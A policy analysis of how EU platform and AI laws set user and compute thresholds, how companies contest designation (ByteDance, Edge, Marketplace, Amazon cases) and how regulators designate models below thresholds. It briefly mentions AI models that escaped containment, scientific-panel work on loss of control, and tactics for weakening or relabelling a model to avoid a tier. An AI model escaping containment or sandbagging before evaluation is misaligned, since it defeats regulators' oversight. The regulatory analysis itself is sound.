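The messaging app Telegram reported 41 million EU users for the six months to February 2024 (Cyprus Mail, *EU in touch with Telegram as it nears criterion for EU tech*, 2024). It gave no new number when an update was due that August (Mezha.Media, *The EU is checking whether Telegram concealed the number of its European*, 2024). Similarweb's data suggested a much larger audience, with an average of 50.7 million Android users in just seven of the 27 member states between February and July (BNN Bloomberg, *EU builds case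 to place Telegram under stricter content scrutiny*, 2024). The Commission's scientific service, the Joint Research Centre, began its own estimate (Gulf News, *Telegram could face greater EU scrutiny*).

Both figures could be roughly correct. The Commission does not count private messaging under the DSA, so a person who only chats with friends on Telegram is not an active recipient. If Telegram had at least 50.7 million users and 41 million of them were active recipients, then at least 19 percent looked at no public content in a typical month, which is quite plausible for a messaging app. An outside analytics firm can estimate how many people open the app, but Telegram is much better placed to know what they do in it. In reply to a 2024 parliamentary question, the Commission said that it had not designated Telegram and that Belgium's regulator was responsible for it.

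Some services publish even less. For January to June 2026, Pexels, a stock photo site, reported only that its average number of users was below 45 million. A regulator cannot tell from a notice like this whether a service has 2 million users or 44 million, or how fast it is growing. The Commission can ask for more information, but it first needs a reason to ask. An AI law that copied the DSA's reporting duty should require the actual number and a short explanation of how the company reached it.

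### User thresholds in the drafts of the AI Act

EU negotiators nearly put the platform laws' user thresholds into the AI Act. In October 2023, Gulf News reported a preliminary plan for extra rules on the biggest AI systems and compared it to the DSA's tiers. Negotiators wanted to address the risks of powerful language models without overburdening start-ups.

The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a negotiating note of 17 October, proposed one tier for "very capable" models, triggered by training compute, and another for general-purpose AI systems "used at scale". A system would enter the second tier with 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Both figures were in square brackets, meaning that negotiators had not settled them. The provider would have to submit to testing by approved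 outsiders and set up a system to assess and reduce risks, including systemic risks. It could ask for an exemption by showing that its system did not pose the risks associated with wide adoption.

On 23 October, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) called the proposed method for deciding which duties apply to which generative AI systems "unclear and complex", according to Agence Europe's *BEUC concerned about outcome of potential final round of inter-institutional negotiations*.

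The next version, which the Council of the European Union circulated on 28 November, dropped the separate tier for widely used systems. Instead, a *model* would enter a single upper tier if it had high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the EU market because of its reach. The draft presumed high-impact capabilities above 10^26 FLOP and significant reach at 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider of a model that met either threshold would have had two weeks to notify the Commission. The draft no longer set a threshold for end users.

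The final Act lowered the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP and moved the threshold of 10,000 business users to the list of criteria in Annex XIII. That move was sensible, because 10,000 is a low number without the DMA's other conditions. Ten thousand developers who each pay EUR 20 a month bring in EUR 2.4 million a year, so a very small company could have entered the upper tier.

Annex XIII's wording also differs from the DMA's in ways that change the total. The DMA counts businesses that were active during the year, while the Annex XIII threshold is met when the provider has made the model available to 10,000 registered business users. Suppose a cloud company with 30,000 registered business customers in the EU adds a model to its catalogue and 400 of them try it. On a literal reading, all 30,000 count. The annex also does not define "business user". The October note had equated business users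 with developers, which would exclude a law firm that buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff.

The annex's other user criterion, the number of registered end users, leaves out people who use a chatbot without an account, whom the DSA would count. The Commission can clarify both criteria by delegated act, and would be wise to do so before relying on either in a contested case.

### One provider, several totals

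An invented provider, Norda, illustrates the difficulties. It offers a chatbot, sells access to its models and publishes the weights of a smaller model. Weights are the numerical values that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. The figures below are for the EU and cover one month, except for downloads, which cover a year.

| Route to users | What Norda can observe | What it does not know |
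|---|---|---|
| Direct chat | 24 million signed-in accounts and 9 million browsers without a login | How many of the browsers belong to account holders |
| Other companies' products | Reports of 20, 12 and 6 million users from three customers | How many people use more than one product |
| Enterprise seats | 3 million paid seats, of which staff used 2 million | How many staff also have private accounts |
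| Automated agents | 40 million agent sessions | How many people gave the instructions |
| Open weights | 2 million downloads | Who runs the model, and for whom |

Norda's chatbot has between 24 and 33 million users. If Norda estimates that 5 million of the 9 million anonymous browsers are duplicates, the total is 28 million. Adding the 2 million active seats makes 30 million, assuming that none of those employees also uses the chatbot at home. Counting all paid seats would add another million people who did not use the product that month.

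The people Norda reaches through other companies make a much bigger difference. A bank, a travel site and a phone maker have built its model into their apps. If nobody uses more than one of these products or Norda's own, the total is

30 + 20 + 12 + 6 = 68 million.

If everyone who uses the three apps also uses Norda's products directly, the total remains 30 million. The 45 million threshold lies between these limits, and Norda cannot tell which side it is on because it receives requests from the three companies' servers and does not see the people behind them. The four companies would have to match their customers' personal data to remove the duplicates, which is the kind of tracking that the DMA and the DSA avoid requiring. A regulator could follow the Zalando ruling and presume the highest total, but that would be harsh because Norda has no control over its customers' apps, whereas Zalando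 ran the whole site and could have designed it to keep better records.

Whether these 38 million users should count depends on the harm a rule addresses. Recital 77 of the DSA leaves out people who come across a platform's content only indirectly, through another company's links or search results. By analogy, Norda would count only its own 30 million users. The AI Act's concept of systemic risk supports counting the 38 million as well, because it includes harm that spreads through other companies' products. A drafter could use the narrow count for duties about how a chatbot treats its users and the wide count for duties about the model itself. For the wide count, the drafter could add up the totals that large customers report and set a higher threshold to allow for the overlap, which would be more practical than demanding an exact number of people.

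Norda's business users are no easier to count. It has 14,000 active business accounts in the EU, but these belong to 9,000 companies because some companies open an account for each department. The DMA's annex normally treats each distinct business account as one user, which puts Norda above the threshold of 10,000, whereas counting companies would put it below. One of the accounts belongs to a software firm that has built Norda's model into a booking tool for 20,000 hairdressers. The hairdressers depend on the model as much as the firm does, but neither total includes them because they have no account with Norda.

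Automated agents weaken the connection between users and activity. Recital 77 of the DSA allows, but does not require, a company to leave out bots if it can do so without extra tracking. A shop with 44 million human visitors and 2 million visiting agents could therefore report either 44 or 46 million. Norda's 40 million agent sessions may come from a few hundred thousand people. The number of people is the right measure for the harms the DSA addresses, since nobody can manipulate or addict a software agent in the sense relevant to the law. But it is the wrong measure for dangerous capability, because five employees who run 10,000 agents could do far more damage in a cyberattack than a million people who ask for recipes, yet they add only five to the user count. The number of agents running at once, or the computing power they use, would measure that danger better.

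Counting users mostly fails for models with open weights. If automated systems that repeatedly fetched the same file account for 90 percent of Norda's 2 million downloads, 200,000 remain. One of these may have been made by a student who never opened the file, and another by a manufacturer that installed the model on 15 million phones. Norda does not require registration, so the downloads produce no registered users, and the presumption in Annex XIII may never apply to the model however widely people use it.

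The negotiators knew about this problem. According to the Council of the European Union's October note, counting users was straightforward for systems supplied through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to a model, but somebody still had to develop a method for systems supplied through a "library", which users run themselves. The final Act does not contain one. The note's partial answer was to make companies that register high-risk AI systems name the model they had built on. A regulator could then count applications instead of people.

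A similar duty on every service that already reports its user numbers under the DSA would reveal many more of the large companies that use open models. It would not reveal private individuals or criminals who run a model on their own machines. A user count also comes too late for open weights, because a developer cannot recall copies that others have already made.

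## Letting companies contest a designation

An accurate count can still put the wrong company in a tier. A browser may have millions of users who barely open it, and a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train may perform poorly. The DMA and the AI Act allow for this by making their thresholds presumptions that a company can try to rebut. The DSA and the US state laws don't allow such rebuttals, so a company can only dispute the figures or the classification, as Zalando did, or challenge the law itself.

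### From notification to decision

Under the DMA, a company that wants to avoid designation must send its arguments with its notification that it has met the thresholds. Within 45 working days, the Commission can reject the arguments and designate the company, accept them, or open a market investigation, which it should aim to finish within five months. A service under investigation has no gatekeeper duties until the Commission lists it in a designation decision.

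The arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated" and must "manifestly call into question" the presumption. In ByteDance v Commission (T-1077/23), the General Court (2024) held that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in Article 3(5) set a high standard, under which a company's arguments must call the presumption into question with a "high degree of plausibility". The court rejected the view of ByteDance, which owns TikTok, that raising doubts should be enough to obtain an investigation, but it also said the Commission could not demand conclusive proof.

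Companies may use non-numerical evidence as long as it relates directly to the thresholds. For example, they can point to how narrowly they passed a threshold or how small their service is compared with others of its kind. They cannot argue that their conduct makes the service more efficient, or about which market they compete in. These arguments take up much of an ordinary competition case, and legislators wrote the DMA partly to avoid such long investigations.

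### ByteDance's challenge

ByteDance notified the Commission on 3 July 2023. The Commission sent its preliminary views 23 days later, gave the company a chance to reply, and designated it on 5 September without opening an investigation. ByteDance sued in November. The court refused to suspend the designation in February 2024 and ruled on the case itself in July, eight months after it was filed. In *DMA*, Pingen (2024) describes the procedure as expedited.

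By then ByteDance accepted that it met all the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the required number. But the company argued that the thresholds overstated its power in Europe.

ByteDance's EU turnover had stayed below EUR 7.5 billion, so it met the financial test only through its market value. ByteDance said that this value came mainly from its business in China and that TikTok's EU revenue was less than 5 percent of the group's worldwide revenue. The court replied that the DMA test uses a company's worldwide value because a company can use wealth from one region to strengthen its position in another. ByteDance could have tried to show that cultural or regulatory barriers prevented it from doing this in Europe. It offered no evidence of this, and TikTok's rapid growth there suggested the opposite.

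The court did find that the Commission made a legal error by dismissing ByteDance's low EU turnover as irrelevant. Low turnover cannot rebut the presumption by itself, since companies would then have to meet both financial tests instead of either one, but it can count alongside other evidence. The error did not change the result because ByteDance's other arguments failed. An AI laboratory with a high valuation and few European sales could also cite its low turnover, though it would need to explain why its valuation did not reflect expected future profits from Europe.

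ByteDance also presented TikTok as a challenger to Meta and Alphabet. It said it had no *ecosystem* of connected services that reinforce one another, that many of its users also used rival platforms, and that TikTok was smaller than Facebook and Instagram. Meta and Alphabet had copied its short videos with Reels and Shorts. Wolters Kluwer's legal commentary *The DMA's Little Piece of Heaven* describes the sections on these points as the most contentious in the judgment.

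The court held that an ecosystem is relevant evidence, but that a service can be an important gateway without one. TikTok had reached half the size of Facebook and Instagram without an ecosystem as large as Meta's. The court accepted that TikTok was a challenger when it launched in Europe in 2018, but it had since strengthened its position despite being imitated, and young users in particular spent a lot of time on it.

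ByteDance appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. At the hearing in May 2026, its lawyer said that 70 to 80 percent of TikTok users also used other platforms, so businesses could reach them elsewhere (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups of users might still depend on TikTok. Courthouse News Service reported that ByteDance also warned that a law written for entrenched companies was being applied to fast-growing challengers, and that the Commission answered that it had to act before such platforms became untouchable.

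The overlap in users was probably ByteDance's best argument, since the DMA's preamble lists a lack of such overlap among the features that make platforms a problem. The burden of proof mattered a lot here, because the Commission only had to suggest that dependent groups might exist. If it had carried the burden, it would have had to identify them and show that businesses could not reach them in other ways.

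On 15 October 2026 Advocate General Andrea Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing the appeal. His opinion covers only some of ByteDance's arguments and does not bind the court, which has yet to rule. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA’s first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that Biondi kept the General Court's standard but restated it as a requirement that a company's arguments be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". The Commission must open an investigation before it can reject arguments that meet this standard. Companies cannot add evidence after submitting the notification.

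Schrepel objects that this reverses the normal rules of competition law, under which the authority bears the burden of proof and a company may present new evidence in court. He searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance ruling. But the reversal was deliberate, because a presumption that a company could defeat by raising doubts would bring back the slow investigations the DMA was meant to replace.

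### The rebuttals that succeeded

Most companies that tried to use the exception succeeded, although the ByteDance ruling makes it look almost impossible to use. The European Commission reports that by April 2026 it had received 15 rebuttals, of which it accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated five. None of the five investigations led to a designation.

| The Commission's response | Services | Outcome |
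|---|---|---|
| Accepted without an investigation | Gmail, Outlook.com, Samsung Internet, TikTok Ads, X Ads, Apple Ads, Apple Maps | Not designated |
| Investigated | iMessage, Bing, Edge, Microsoft Advertising, X | Not designated |
| Rejected | TikTok, Messenger, Marketplace | Designated, though a court later annulled the decision on Marketplace |

Companies therefore succeeded for 12 of the 15 services, or 80 percent. Nine of those 12 belonged to companies that were gatekeepers for another service, which made a mistaken exemption less harmful. For example, Microsoft has to let people change their default browser easily because Windows is designated, whether or not its browser is.

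The Commission's reasoning is documented in most detail for that browser, Edge, because a competitor challenged the decision in court. Opera Norway, which makes the Opera browser, wanted Microsoft to be required to show Edge users a list of alternatives. On 2 September 2026 the General Court dismissed its case and upheld all three of the Commission's reasons, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union.

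The Commission's main reason was that people used Edge much less than its rivals. Edge had many users but only 5.8 percent of web page views in Europe in December 2022, against 59 percent for Chrome and 22 percent for Safari, according to PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026). The court held that the number of users does not outweigh other evidence. Fewer than a third of the business users and other companies the Commission asked considered Edge important or crucial.

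Microsoft also had limited control over Edge, which relies on Blink, the engine that turns a web page's code into what the user sees. Administrators of the separate Chromium project must approve changes to Blink. Microsoft had abandoned its own engine because website owners no longer made their pages work with it.

Opera's strongest evidence concerned Microsoft's ecosystem. Edge comes installed on Windows, opens links from other Microsoft programs, and used to show a message discouraging people who tried to download a rival. The court accepted these facts but found they had not helped Edge enough. On Windows computers, people spent 20 to 30 percent of their browsing time in Edge and 50 to 60 percent in Chrome, which most of them would have had to download.

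Bing, Microsoft's search engine, is a very large online search engine (VLOSE) under the DSA, but the Commission found that it was not an important gateway under the DMA. PPC Land puts Bing's share of EU search use at 3 to 5 percent. The two results are consistent because a search engine can reach enough people to spread harmful content widely even if businesses can easily do without it.

The Commission closed its investigations into iMessage and X on the same general ground, that neither was an important gateway between businesses and users. Gmail and Outlook.com had avoided designation because email's open standards let people write to customers of any other provider. Apple notified the Commission about Apple Ads and Apple Maps on 27 November 2025, and the Commission responded on 5 February 2026, according to its *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).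 It found that neither was an important gateway.

The services in these successful challenges were mostly small beside their rivals or of limited use to businesses, and the companies could often point to a market leader that had overcome whatever advantages their service had. TikTok, by contrast, was half the size of its main rivals and growing fast.

### What Meta and Apple disputed

Meta won part of its case because the Commission had looked at old data. Marketplace, the section of Facebook where people buy and sell goods, exceeded the threshold for business users in the three years before designation. On 31 July 2023, five weeks before the designation, Meta limited the number of listings each user could publish. This change removed the criterion the Commission had used to identify business users.

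On 3 June 2026 the General Court annulled the Marketplace designation, the Court of Justice of the European Union reported. The General Court held that the Commission should have considered the change and explained what difference it made, rather than relying solely on the previous three years. The ruling had little practical effect because the Commission had already taken Marketplace off its list in April 2025, as it told Agence Europe in *European Commission expects “limited” impact following cancellation of Meta’s designation as gatekeeper* (2026).

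Meta lost its challenge to Messenger's designation. It had argued that Messenger was part of Facebook and that the Commission should not count people who used both. The court found that Messenger has its own apps and works independently of Facebook, so all of its users count. It also held that the Commission did not have to investigate, because Meta's arguments had not met the standard.

Apple claimed that its app stores for phones, tablets, watches, computers and televisions were separate services, and that only the iPhone store met the DMA's thresholds. The General Court rejected this on 8 July 2026 because all five stores connect app developers with users, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital services* (2026). Apple also challenged the DMA's interoperability rules, which require it to let other companies' products work with its own. The court refused to examine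 that challenge because the designation was not based on those rules. It also held that Apple could not challenge the classification of iMessage as a messaging service, because the classification imposed no duties while iMessage was not designated.

AI developers could make similar arguments. A provider might describe each updated version of a model as a new one with its own small training run, or weaken a model shortly before the regulator decides whether it belongs in the tier. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address the first tactic by treating everything a provider develops from one large pretraining run as the same model. The Marketplace judgment suggests that a regulator would have to respond properly to a late change to the model itself, which it could do by testing the changed model and checking whether the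 developer could easily reverse the change.

### Amazon's attack on the DSA tier

The DSA allows no exceptions to its threshold, so in Amazon v Commission (T-367/23), Amazon challenged the lawfulness of the tier itself. It claimed that online marketplaces do not create systemic risks in the DSA's sense, and that the extra duties violated its fundamental rights, including its freedom to conduct a business and its rights to property and equal treatment.

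The General Court dismissed the case on 19 November 2025. It agreed that the duties could be expensive and require Amazon to reorganise parts of its business, but found this interference justified. The EU's legislators have wide discretion and could reasonably conclude that a marketplace with more than 45 million users may expose many people to illegal products and other harm. The court also upheld the duties to offer recommendations without profiling, publish an archive of advertisements and share data with researchers. Amazon said it would appeal.

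The judgment suggests that if a simple number is a reasonable guide to risk, legislators may be able to put a whole class of companies in a tier without letting each one prove that it is harmless. This is easier to accept under the DSA because a marketplace with few risks still has to assess them and pay for an audit, but has less to put right afterwards. An AI law could similarly require every developer above the threshold to test its model, and reserve the most expensive safeguards for models that do badly in the tests.

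### The exception in the AI Act

Article 52 of the AI Act also puts the burden on the provider, which must show that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk as the Act defines it. The Commission's guidelines adopt the DMA's test of whether the provider's arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

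A provider's most promising argument is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The provider must supply benchmark results or, if the model is unfinished, forecasts of them. The Commission strongly advises the provider to describe anything else that could affect the model's abilities, such as its architecture, number of parameters, training data and methods, and the tools it will use. The Commission will also consider how far the training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, much as it considers how far a platform exceeds the DMA's user thresholds.

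A provider may instead accept that its model is highly capable but claim that it presents no systemic risk. It cannot rely on its safeguards to prove this. If a laboratory has trained a model to refuse questions about pathogens, the guidelines treat the refusals as a way of managing a risk that the provider must still assess. This rule is sensible because safeguards can fail, and the duties exist partly to check whether the safeguards work. The DMA similarly rejects claims that a gatekeeper's conduct is efficient.

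Arguments about size and market position, which most DMA rebuttals rely on, do little to help an AI provider contest a designation. The DMA refers to the circumstances in which a service operates, whereas Article 52 of the AI Act refers to the "specific characteristics" of the model. A start-up with no customers therefore cannot avoid designation by pointing to a competitor with a hundred million. Even showing that a model has low reach would address only part of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

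Microsoft's arguments against designating Edge would also suit AI rules poorly. A browser with a tenth of Chrome's page views gives its owner much less power over websites, but a model with a tenth of a rival's users can be just as useful to someone planning an attack. Microsoft also has less control over websites because Edge relies on another company's technology, but a developer that relies on another laboratory's model may still distribute all of that model's dangerous capabilities.

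The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and expects the required level of ability to rise. If leading models score 90 on a benchmark and a new model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP scores 55, its provider has a good case for the exception, which keeps an ageing compute threshold from covering ordinary models. Compute alone would be weak evidence, as Anthropic's 2026 models show.

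But a model does not become less dangerous when its competitors improve. If a model that scores 90 can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, a later model with the same abilities can too, even if the leading models now score 150 on a harder version of the test. The later model's provider could still argue that it is not among the most advanced. The Commission's power to designate models below the threshold has the same weakness, because it also depends on a comparison with the leading models. A fixed list of dangerous abilities that rule out an exemption would close this gap.

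### Deciding what happens during the dispute

A strict standard of proof saves time and makes it harder for powerful companies to delay their duties, but it also subjects challengers that might have deserved an exemption to those duties. A looser standard gives these challengers a better hearing but encourages all other companies to ask for an investigation too. The harm from the resulting delay depends on whether the duties apply while the regulator decides.

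| Law | Can a company argue that it is an exception? | What is likely to help | Duties during the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMA | Yes, with its notification | Low use compared with rivals, few dependent businesses, limited control | None for that service until the Commission lists it |
| DSA | No | A lower user count or a different classification | Begin four months after notification of the designation |
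| AI Act | Yes, with its notification | Evidence that the model is well behind the most advanced ones | Apply throughout |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Compute or revenue below the threshold | Apply throughout |

Microsoft notified the Commission about Edge on 3 July 2023 and received the final decision 224 days later, on 12 February 2024. Edge had no duties under the DMA during that time. If Edge had been a gateway, rival browsers would have lost some users, a loss they could partly recover. An AI laboratory that replaces its leading model every six months would have released and withdrawn a model before an investigation of that length ended. If the laboratory could suspend its safety duties by contesting its designation, it might never have to perform them.

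The AI Act avoids this problem because a provider that presents arguments against designation keeps its duties until the Commission tells it that its arguments have been accepted. An AI regulator can therefore take longer than a competition regulator over a difficult case without leaving the public unprotected. The burden of waiting falls on the provider instead, and Article 52 gives the Commission no deadline for its answer. A short deadline, like the DMA's 45 working days, would reduce that burden.

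Continuing duties do not remove the need for a demanding standard, since a mistaken exemption still leaves a dangerous model outside the tier. Imagine that a strict standard keeps three contested models in the tier, two harmless and one dangerous, and that a looser one would release all three. If evaluating each model costs EUR 10 million, the strict standard costs EUR 30 million more. It is worth that amount if evaluating the dangerous model has more than a 3 percent chance of preventing EUR 1 billion of damage:

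30 million ÷ 1 billion = 3 percent.

ByteDance's complaint about challengers is weaker against a safety tier than against a competition tier. A new laboratory may deserve help paying for evaluations, but having fewer customers than a larger company doesn't make its model safer.

An AI law should nevertheless be more flexible than the DMA about when companies can present evidence. Platforms that contest a designation usually have years of data on their users. An AI provider may have to notify the Commission before the main training run begins, when it can offer only forecasts of what the model will do, and Article 52 has it submit its arguments with that notification. The provider should be able to present evidence again once it has tested the finished model, and its duties should continue in the meantime.

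Someone also needs to be able to challenge a mistaken exemption. The General Court let Opera sue over the Edge decision because it directly affected Opera as a competitor with a similar number of users. People at risk from a wrongly exempted AI model would find it much harder to show that the decision affected them individually, and a rival laboratory might prefer a lenient precedent. The regulator should therefore publish each exemption with its reasons and the main test results, leaving out details that would help an attacker, so that independent researchers can check whether the model is as weak as its provider said.

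## Correcting the numbers: designation below the threshold, revision and release

Companies have good reason to contest a threshold that wrongly includes them but not to report one that wrongly leaves them out, so a regulator or a competitor has to spot the second kind of mistake. A figure that identified the largest platforms or the most advanced models when legislators chose it may also cover a quite different group a few years later. EU law therefore lets the Commission designate services and models that do not meet the thresholds, release those that no longer belong in a tier, and change some of the thresholds.

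### iPadOS, a narrow miss

Apple's tablet operating system, iPadOS, was the first service to enter the DMA's tier without meeting the thresholds. The Commission opened an investigation into it on 5 September 2023, the day it designated Apple's phone operating system. It found that iPadOS had about 110,000 business users, eleven times the required number. The number of end users was close to 45 million and likely to rise.

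The Commission designated iPadOS on 29 April 2024 because users and developers would find it hard to leave. Apple's other products discouraged users from switching to a different tablet, and developers who left would lose a large and profitable audience, especially for games.

This case was easy because Apple was already a gatekeeper, the Commission knew its business well, and only one figure fell short. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if a developer with several models in the upper tier trained another with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, a tenth below the EU threshold. The regulator would already know how the developer trains its models and could compare the new model's test results with those of the others.

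### Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services

Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure were harder cases because the DMA's user count does not suit cloud computing. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that cloud providers had avoided designation because most of their sales come from contracts with enterprises, which makes individual users difficult to count. The DMA's annex counts the paying customers who use a cloud service themselves, but not the people who use the websites and apps that run on it. If an airline with ten million passengers keeps its booking system on Azure, those passengers do not count as Azure's end users, even though none of them could book a flight if Azure failed.

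The Commission opened investigations into Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure on 18 November 2025. It told the companies on 25 June 2026 that it was inclined to designate the two services, and did so on 8 December. It gave its reasons in *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*. AWS and Azure are the two largest cloud providers in the EU, and businesses in travel, healthcare, finance and retail need them to run services for consumers. The Commission also found that the two had led the market for nearly two decades, though this fits AWS, which launched in 2006, better than Azure, which opened to customers in 2010.

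The other reasons concern the difficulty of leaving either cloud. Businesses depend on the two clouds because of their size and range, and proprietary technical features make it hard to switch providers. Large investments in AI services reinforce this dependence, because businesses increasingly need such services for their own products. A company that has built its customer support around one cloud's AI service, for example, has more to rebuild if it moves. None of the published reasons concerns whether a model in either cloud is dangerous.

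Both companies had objected when the investigations began. Amazon said the cloud market was dynamic and offered customers plenty of choice, and that designation risked stifling invention and raising costs for European companies. Microsoft called the European market innovative and highly competitive. The market shares partly support their objections. Kirkwood puts AWS at about 28 percent of the world market, Azure at 21 percent and Google Cloud at 14 percent. Under EU competition law, a company is normally presumed dominant only at a share of around 50 percent.

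But the DMA does not require dominance, and a choice between three large clouds helps a new customer much more than it helps a company that has spent ten years building on AWS. A Microsoft outage in November 2026 showed how far this dependence extends, disrupting government services, healthcare, schools and policing, according to Kirkwood. The Commission therefore makes a convincing case that customers are dependent, but a less convincing one that designation will reduce that dependence.

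One reason for doubt is that legislators wrote the DMA mostly with other services in mind. Gatekeepers must let people switch between software offered through their services and take their data elsewhere. Those two duties make sense for cloud computing, but few of the others do. A third investigation, opened on the same day as the other two, is still examining whether the DMA can deal with unfair practices in cloud computing. The Commission has thus put the services in the tier before deciding whether the tier's duties suit them.

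The outcome is almost the reverse of the one for Microsoft's browser, Edge, which had enough users but too little influence over businesses. Like a cloud provider, a model developer that sells mainly to other companies may never see the people its model reaches. An AI law that counted users would need a qualitative route for designating such developers, or it would miss some of the most widely used models.

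That route is slow, though. The table compares the two EU cases with a British one.

| Service | Investigation opened | Designation | Time taken | When duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPadOS (DMA) | 5 September 2023 | 29 April 2024 | 237 days | Six months after designation |
| AWS and Azure (DMA) | 18 November 2025 | 8 December 2026 | 385 days | Six months after designation |
| Google's general search (UK) | 14 January 2025 | 10 October 2025 | 269 days | When the regulator imposes specific requirements |

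AWS and Azure will have to comply by June 2027, almost 19 months after the investigations began. That delay is tolerable for market positions that took more than 15 years to build, but too long for AI models.

### Duties for a position that is not yet entrenched

After an investigation under Article 17 of the DMA, the Commission can also designate a company whose position is not yet entrenched but foreseeably soon will be. It may impose only some of the duties on such an emerging gatekeeper. These include letting businesses offer better prices elsewhere, allowing rival app stores, and making it easy for people to take their data with them. The Commission must choose the duties that are necessary to stop the company from entrenching itself by unfair means. None of the seven companies designated by April 2026 was designated this way.

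The idea is more useful for AI than its lack of use under the DMA suggests. A developer that has ordered enough chips for a very large training run will foreseeably cross a compute threshold, even if it has never trained an advanced model. An AI law could apply a few duties at that point and the rest later. Security should be among the early duties, because a developer cannot recall a model once a thief has copied it. A yearly public report can wait until the developer has an advanced model to report on.

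If regulators are too quick to predict that a company will cross the threshold, a start-up that announces an ambitious project to impress investors might have to pay for a security programme it never needs. Basing predictions on firm commitments, such as signed contracts for computing power, would avoid most of these cases.

### Strategic market status in the United Kingdom

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 sets no user threshold. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can designate a company as having "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity if it has both substantial and entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in that activity. A company can have such a position because it is large, many other businesses use its service, it could extend its power into other activities, or it can influence how other businesses behave.

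The law's only numerical thresholds limit designation to companies whose group turnover exceeds GBP 25 billion worldwide or GBP 1 billion in the UK. As in the US state laws on AI, the revenue test exempts smaller companies. Large turnover creates no presumption of market power, and the CMA still has to prove the rest of its case.

A CMA investigation normally lasts up to nine months and a designation five years. The CMA designated Google for general search in October 2025, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms later that month. After designation, the CMA writes conduct requirements for each company, so the duties can fit the problem it has found, which avoids the awkward position of the cloud providers under the DMA.

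A test like this has no user threshold to become outdated, and a company cannot escape designation by staying just below one. But the regulator must assess market power at least five years ahead, which is close to guesswork in AI. ChatGPT did not exist five years before the Google decision. The CMA included the AI summaries in Google's search results but left out Gemini, Google's AI assistant, and promised to keep that exclusion under review.

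For a safety tier, the British test's market power requirement would be a bigger problem than its five-year forecast. The requirement would prevent the CMA from using the test against a laboratory with a dangerous model and few customers, however much discretion it had. An AI law could borrow the method, in which a regulator investigates and then writes suitable duties, without borrowing the test.

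### Alerts from the AI Act's scientific panel

Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel. The panel has up to 60 independent experts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). They can raise an alert if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the upper tier. A simple majority must approve the alert, which has to state the facts and the reasons for concern.

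Even if it does not lead to designation, an alert allows the AI Office to request documents from the provider, evaluate the model and ask for changes. A smaller group of experts, at least a third of the panel, can also authorise one of its members to ask the Commission to request information. These powers partly make up for the slowness of designation, since the regulator can start examining a model while deciding whether it belongs in the tier.

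The Commission must base its decision on an overall assessment. In the recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, the criteria include a model's autonomy, how easily its use can be scaled up, and the tools it can access. These criteria are well suited to assessing a smaller model that works as an agent. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP might be harmless as a chatbot but much more dangerous with access to a company's network and permission to run code.

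The alert system started late. In July 2025 MLex reported that the Commission planned to rely on alerts to investigate possible violations during the year before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. But the Commission did not appoint the experts until 1 June 2026, so no panel could raise an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

The Commission does not appear to have designated any model below the threshold so far. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which covers the meeting of 23 November 2026, mentions neither an alert nor a designation. The experts had contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment, and they were still scoping their first projects, on topics such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*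 notes that the AI Office had sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Starting with fact-gathering is reasonable for a new regulator, but it leaves the power to designate models below the threshold untested.

Staffing may limit how often the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times article summarised by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. If each designation took four of them six months, the unit could complete at most 20 a year, with no time for other work.

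The Commission can also designate a model above the threshold if its provider has failed to notify the Commission, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* explains, but it first has to find the model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has tried to list every publicly known model trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. By about mid-2025 it had found 33, plus another 22 that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out.

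Where developers disclosed too little for a direct calculation, Epoch inferred compute mainly from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known figures, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.2. With an error of that size, the true figure behind an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 could be anywhere from about 7 × 10^24, below the threshold, to 3.3 × 10^25, far above it. An estimate this uncertain is enough to justify questioning the provider but hardly enough for a designation.

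*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that civil society groups raised this problem in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. The groups argued that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. That capacity would help with both kinds of missed model.

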